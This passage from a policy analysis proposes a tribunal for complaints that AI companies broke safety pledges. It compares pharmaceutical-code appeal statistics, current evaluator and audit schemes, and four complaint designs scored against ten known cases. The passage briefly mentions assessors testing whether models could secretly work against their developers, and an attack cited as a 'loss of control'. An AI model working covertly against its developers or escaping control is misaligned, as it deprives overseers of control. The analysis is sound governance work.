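To decide simple cases within 20 business days, the NAD's fast track limits each side to five pages and the challenger to five exhibits. An AI tribunal could use the same limits for complaints that a promised document is missing. A dispute over a skipped test would take longer, so the tribunal should demand the records on the day it accepts the complaint, before they can be lost.

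### Who appeals

Complainants seldom use their right to appeal against a PMCPA ruling. For complaints received from 2022 to 2024, they appealed in eight of 356 cases, while the accused companies appealed in 28.

| Appeals, complaints from 2022 to 2024 | By complainants | By accused companies |
|---|---|---|
| Cases appealed | 8 | 28 |
| Cases where the appeal succeeded at least partly | 5 (63%) | 18 (64%) |
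| Individual points appealed | 49 | 81 |
| Individual points won | 10 (20%) | 46 (57%) |

On appeal, complainants won at least one point about as often as companies did, but they won far fewer of the points they raised. One likely reason is that the complainant still bears the burden of proof on appeal, under the PMCPA's *4 Code of Practice Appeal Board*. A company can win by showing a weakness in the case against it, while a complainant who lost earlier must supply the proof that was missing. Companies may also choose their points better, since they have lawyers and know what their own files contain.

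Outsiders can appeal for free, but among complaints from 2024, cases with an appeal lasted 66 weeks on average, compared with 50 for those that ended with the panel. A doctor who reported a misleading leaflet may not care enough to wait, and someone the PMCPA can't contact is unlikely to appeal.

If AI companies appealed more often than complainants, the tribunal's appeal body would mostly hear arguments that the panel had been too strict. It could correct for this by reviewing a random sample of the cases that companies won, including some dismissed at screening.

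## Testing combinations of rules on known AI cases

Nobody can yet bring or appeal a complaint about an AI safety pledge in the way people do at the PMCPA. Several new schemes check AI companies' safety work, but as of late November 2026 none accepts complaints that a company has broken a pledge.

### Where someone could complain today

On 29 September 2026, executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company agreed to set up internal controls, a team to check them, assessments by an outside auditor or evaluator, and a board committee to receive the reports, according to the text in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). The accord has no legal force. Kumari, in *US AI accord*, adds that it sets no common auditor or testing method. The accord gives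 outsiders nobody to complain to and does not require the board committees to publish the reports they receive.

Anthropic and OpenAI have also let outside evaluators into their companies. CNA reports that Anthropic is developing three levels of access. Evaluators at the lowest level, such as the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those at the two higher levels, including METR at the top, can publish without it.

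OpenAI signed agreements with METR and three other assessors on 16 November. In many cases OpenAI approves the assessors' team members and chooses which staff they may speak to, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). None of the four projects checks whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments, as the blogger thezvi points out in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

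One of the assessors, Apollo Research, can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so. If a tester told Apollo about a cancelled test, the final report might therefore mention that OpenAI refused to confirm something without mentioning the test.

California passed two laws on AI auditing in September 2026. Under SB 813, a state agency will recognise expert bodies that assess AI risks. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) creates no complaint route and does not require any company to be audited. From 2029, AB 1405 will let people report misconduct, but only misconduct by registered AI auditors. Under the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the agency "may" investigate such a report, and an auditor gives its findings to the company it audited.

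| Scheme | Who may report a suspected breach | Must anyone answer? | Is the result public? |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | Internal and outside reviewers, to the board committee | The committee must see that the company fixes problems | Not required |
| Anthropic's evaluators | The evaluators | No duty to answer outsiders | Yes at the higher two levels, with redactions |
| OpenAI's assessors | The assessors, within an agreed scope | No duty to answer outsiders | Partly |
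| SB 813 | Nobody | No | Yearly reports, on methods only |
| AB 1405, from 2029 | Anyone, about auditors only | The agency may investigate | Not required |

President Trump has also said he is considering a ten-member committee to oversee AI safety, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*, but he has not said how it would work. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) explains that his new Super Intelligence Force coordinates federal policy and has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities. No way to complain to either body has been announced.

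The courts may answer some questions instead. California sued OpenAI in November. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the state's attorney general called the attack on Hugging Face one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control". But a state can sue only over a suspected breach of the law.

### Four designs and a test

A drafter could combine the rules on who may bring a case in many ways. Four designs cover most of the range:

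- Rivals only: other AI companies may complain, and nobody else.
- Open: anyone may complain, including staff, but the tribunal tells the company who complained, as the NAD does.
- Monitored: the open design, plus compulsory deposit of documents and a tribunal that checks them and opens its own cases.
- Full: the monitored design, plus a protected channel for insiders and a power to demand records.

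A case passes the test if someone eligible to complain would have known about the conduct, had enough evidence to get through screening, and had a reason to file. In the monitored and full designs, the tribunal also counts as eligible. In the full design, a specific reason for suspicion is enough to get through screening, because the tribunal can demand the rest of the evidence. A complaint that passes the test can still lose at the ruling.

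In this test, complainants may rely on public documents and company statements, but not on press reports of what staff revealed. Otherwise the test would credit the tribunal with work journalists did.

All the scores are the author's judgement, and another reader could reasonably change several of them.

### Three cases worked through

**A missing report.** It was public knowledge that OpenAI had published no safety report on GPT-4.1, and a complainant could have cited the G7 code. The tribunal would then have to decide whether OpenAI owed a report on that model.

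Rivals knew too, but they had little reason to file because they risked a counter-complaint. A watchdog could have written the complaint in an afternoon. The rivals-only design fails on this case, and the other three designs pass.

**Missing computing power.** Only staff could have shown that OpenAI's Superalignment team didn't get all the computing power it was promised. The open design would have let them complain, but OpenAI would have learned their names, and Kahn's sources would not risk being named even in a newspaper. The case fails under the open design because staff would have had no reason to file.

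Under the monitored design, a low quarterly figure would have given the tribunal grounds to open a case.

This is the least certain score because the company would write the figures and decide what counted as safety research. The Decoder's *OpenAI gives US government early access to new frontier AI models* reports that, after criticism in 2024, Altman reaffirmed a pledge to give at least 20% of OpenAI's computing resources to "safety measures", which could cover much more than one team's work. The full design would help because researchers could explain confidentially what the figures included, and the tribunal could check the figures against the computing records.

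**A self-reported breach.** None of the ten tabulated cases began with a company's own report, but Anthropic has publicly admitted that it had not fully complied with its safety policy. Although the admission was strong evidence, rivals would still have worried about a counter-complaint. Under the other three designs, a researcher could have filed a complaint quoting the admission, or Anthropic could have reported itself to the tribunal.

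It is less clear that Anthropic would have done so. A company chooses the wording of an admission it publishes, but a tribunal would write its own ruling and might impose a charge. If every candid admission led to a complaint from someone else, companies would soon make fewer of them. The tribunal should therefore treat a prompt public admission as a self-report and waive the charge, even if an outsider files first.

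### The scores

The table lists the result for each of the ten cases and, for each case that fails, the main condition that nobody eligible to complain would have met.

| Case | Rivals only | Open | Monitored | Full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bing test in India | No: knowledge | No: evidence | No: evidence | No: evidence |
| Superalignment team | No: knowledge | No: reason | Yes | Yes |
| GPT-4o | No: knowledge | No: reason | No: evidence | Yes |
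| Deep Research | No: reason | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro report | No: reason | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro testers | No: reason | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Llama 4 | No: reason | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| GPT-4.1 | No: reason | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | No: reason | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Hugging Face attack | No: evidence | No: evidence | No: evidence | Yes |
| **All ten** | **0** | **6** | **7** | **9** |
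| Promises to publish or explain (5) | 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Promises about internal conduct (5) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 |

A complaint about the Indian test fails even under the full design, because it may have been impossible to show that Microsoft had publicly promised the board's review in 2022. If that promise had been on a tribunal's register, a tip from one of Kokotajlo's colleagues would have been enough for the tribunal to request the board's records.

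In the GPT-4o case, a deposited list of tests would have shown that OpenAI tested the model for a week, which looks unremarkable on its own. A tester could have added how rushed the work was, and that would have got the complaint through screening, even if the complaint later failed.

A complaint about the Hugging Face attack would need evidence that OpenAI kept developing the models after they became "critical". Training records could settle whether it did, but only the full design lets the tribunal demand them.

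The count of zero for rivals depends entirely on assumptions about their motives. If competitors had ignored the risk of a counter-complaint, they could have brought the same six cases as everyone else. A company with a clean record might well have complained about one of the late reports, so zero may be slightly too low.

### How much the totals depend on doubtful cases

Companies dispute many of these accusations. The next table leaves out the four cases whose status is simply disputed or unsettled: GPT-4o, the Gemini testers, GPT-5.3-Codex and the Hugging Face attack. Its last row also leaves out cases where the company's conduct is on record but the breach is disputed or unclear. That leaves the Indian test, the Superalignment team and Deep Research.

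| Cases counted | Number | Rivals only | Open | Monitored | Full |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 10 | 0 | 6 | 7 | 9 |
| Without the four disputed or unsettled cases | 6 | 0 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Without any doubt about the breach | 3 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

In both smaller counts, the full design does no better than the monitored one, because its lead came from GPT-4o and the Hugging Face attack, which those counts leave out. It would lead by one case if the Indian test counted as a broken public pledge. The known cases are therefore weak evidence for the insider channel and the power to demand records. Drug marketing offers stronger evidence, since insiders there described conduct that outsiders almost never reported.

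The results also depend heavily on whether the open design hides complainants' names. If it did, the researchers who talked to reporters about the Superalignment team and GPT-4o might have filed complaints. The open and monitored designs would then each catch eight cases, compared with nine for the full design. The counts would be the same if complainants could rely on press reports. But eight is probably too optimistic, because the PMCPA already hides names and few insiders' complaints go ahead there.

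The selection problem affects every row. All ten cases became public without a tribunal, mostly because outsiders could see them, and an open rule handles such cases well. Suppose twelve more breaches inside companies remain secret, as in the earlier illustration, and the full design would catch a quarter of them and the open design none. The open design would then catch six of 22 breaches (27%) and the full design 12 (55%). Both rates would be lower than in the table, but the gap between the designs would double from three cases to six.

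Hindsight also favours the full design, because anyone who writes rules after reading about ten breaches will tend to write rules that catch those ten. A fairer test would fix the rules first and then score them against whatever breaches come to light over the next few years.

### What each design costs

| Design | Staff | Weak complaints | Secrets at risk | Companies' likely willingness to join |
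|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rivals only | A handful | Few | Few, mostly in companies' own filings | High |
| Open | More, mainly for screening | Many | Few | Fairly high |
| Monitored | Several specialist reviewers | Many, though early checks settle some | Unpublished test lists and risk assessments | Lower |
| Full | The most, including investigators | Many, plus some false tips | Internal records of every kind | Lowest |

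Checking the 480 documents a year estimated earlier would take four or five full-time specialists, if each document took one specialist two days.

Investigating conduct inside companies takes far more work. Apollo is sending a team of six to OpenAI for four months, which equals 24 months of one person's time. Doing the same at all sixteen companies every year would take 32 full-time staff. Checking whether a company ran a promised test is much easier than answering Apollo's questions, such as whether models could secretly work against their developers, so 32 is better treated as an upper limit.

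Access to records doesn't help much without people to read them. The three outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack spent six days at OpenAI. According to Mother Jones, they had so much material that they handed much of the analysis to AI agents, which they said had "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers."

The only official cost estimate for anything similar comes from California. A state agency expected AB 1405's register of auditors and its misconduct reports to cost $5 million to $10 million a year, according to the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025). That estimate was for an earlier version of the bill, and running the register doesn't involve judging AI developers.

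AI companies could afford such sums. Anthropic expects to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years, an average of at least $200 million a year, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Qualified people are harder to find. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, says few organisations can carry out rigorous and secure assessments of the most advanced models.

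The tribunal would also need staff without ties to its members. Accenture, the first embedded evaluator at Anthropic, already runs a joint business group with Anthropic. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

**Weak complaints.** Allowing only rivals to complain would keep most weak complaints out. At the PMCPA, companies' complaints about each other go ahead far more often than the public's do. The monitored design could reduce the number of weak complaints by telling people what the tribunal has already checked. Someone who can see that a system card arrived on time has no reason to complain that it is missing. The full design would add tips that nobody outside the company can check.

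**Disclosure risk.** AI companies worry that outside evaluators could carry secrets to competitors. The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* carries a Reuters report of one proposal to bar evaluators from working inside two companies at once. A tribunal couldn't apply that rule to all its staff, because it would judge every member company. It could assign separate investigators to each company, but the people who rule on cases would still see material from several.

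### The case for a narrower tribunal

The best argument against the full design is that companies would refuse to join. A voluntary tribunal has no power over companies that stay out, so strict rules would expose nothing if no company accepted them. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, published a system card for its v3.2 model that mentioned no pre-release safety tests. Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* points out that the company may have run tests without disclosing them, and that outsiders can't know. Even under the full design, the tribunal couldn't find out unless DeepSeek signed the contract.

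We can use the scores to estimate how many companies would have to refuse to join to cancel out the benefit of stricter rules. If all companies break pledges equally often, the share of breaches the tribunal exposes is the share of companies that join multiplied by the share of members' breaches it catches. The open design caught six cases and the full design nine, so the full design exposes more as long as it attracts more than two-thirds as many members. For promises about internal conduct, the open design caught one case and the full design four, so the full design needs only just over a quarter as many members.

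But some companies break pledges more often than others, or at least are accused of it more often. Six of the ten cases concern OpenAI. If OpenAI alone refused to join the full design, that design would catch only three cases, the two about Gemini and the one about Llama 4. The open design with OpenAI as a member would still catch six. Companies that expect to lose cases also have the most reason to refuse to join, so refusals would probably reduce the number of cases caught by more than the simple formula implies.

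The evidence on willingness is mixed. Microsoft's chief executive attended the White House meeting in September but did not sign the one-page accord, which has no legal force. That is discouraging, though Hindustan Times doesn't say whether the White House asked him to sign.

In September Altman committed OpenAI to giving evaluators access like an employee's. The November agreements give them much less, and the three safety researchers whom OpenAI had fired called this a retreat from his promise. A company might likewise welcome a tribunal in public and then bargain over every record the tribunal requested.

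Anthropic moved in the opposite direction. According to Reuters' sources, Anthropic and OpenAI were both still seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish as late as 5 October. Ten days later, Anthropic announced that it could not veto METR's findings. Anthropic disputes Reuters' account of some of its talks, but if the account is roughly right, a company can change its position within days when under outside scrutiny.

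Even if every company joined, a tribunal that heard complaints only from rivals would have caught none of the ten cases. The open design is easier to defend, but outside readers had already exposed all six of the cases it would catch. It would usefully make companies answer complaints and would publish a ruling, but it would uncover very little that was still secret.

Delaying strict rules could make them easier to accept. Companies could sign the whole contract at the start, but the insider channel and the power to demand records would take effect only once five of the six companies behind the White House accord had signed. No company would then have to open its files while its main competitors kept theirs closed. Until then, the tribunal could work under the monitored design and show that it can keep secrets. But two companies could block the stricter rules indefinitely by not signing,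 so the contract would also need a fixed date on which those rules take effect regardless.

Governments could offer companies legal protection in return for joining. An early version of SB 813 offered it to developers that had their models certified. If someone sued over harm caused by a certified model, the court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the other side proved otherwise, according to the bill's history in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). The legislature dropped that presumption, and under the final law, an audit is only relevant evidence in such a lawsuit. A similar benefit for tribunal members might attract companies that would otherwise refuse to join, but it could also protect a careless company that joined mainly for the legal advantage.

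The other possibility is to compel companies by law. The Decoder reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, now wants the law to require testing by qualified third parties for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. Such a law would deal with companies that refuse to have their models tested, but it would not reveal whether a company had given its safety researchers the computing power it promised them.
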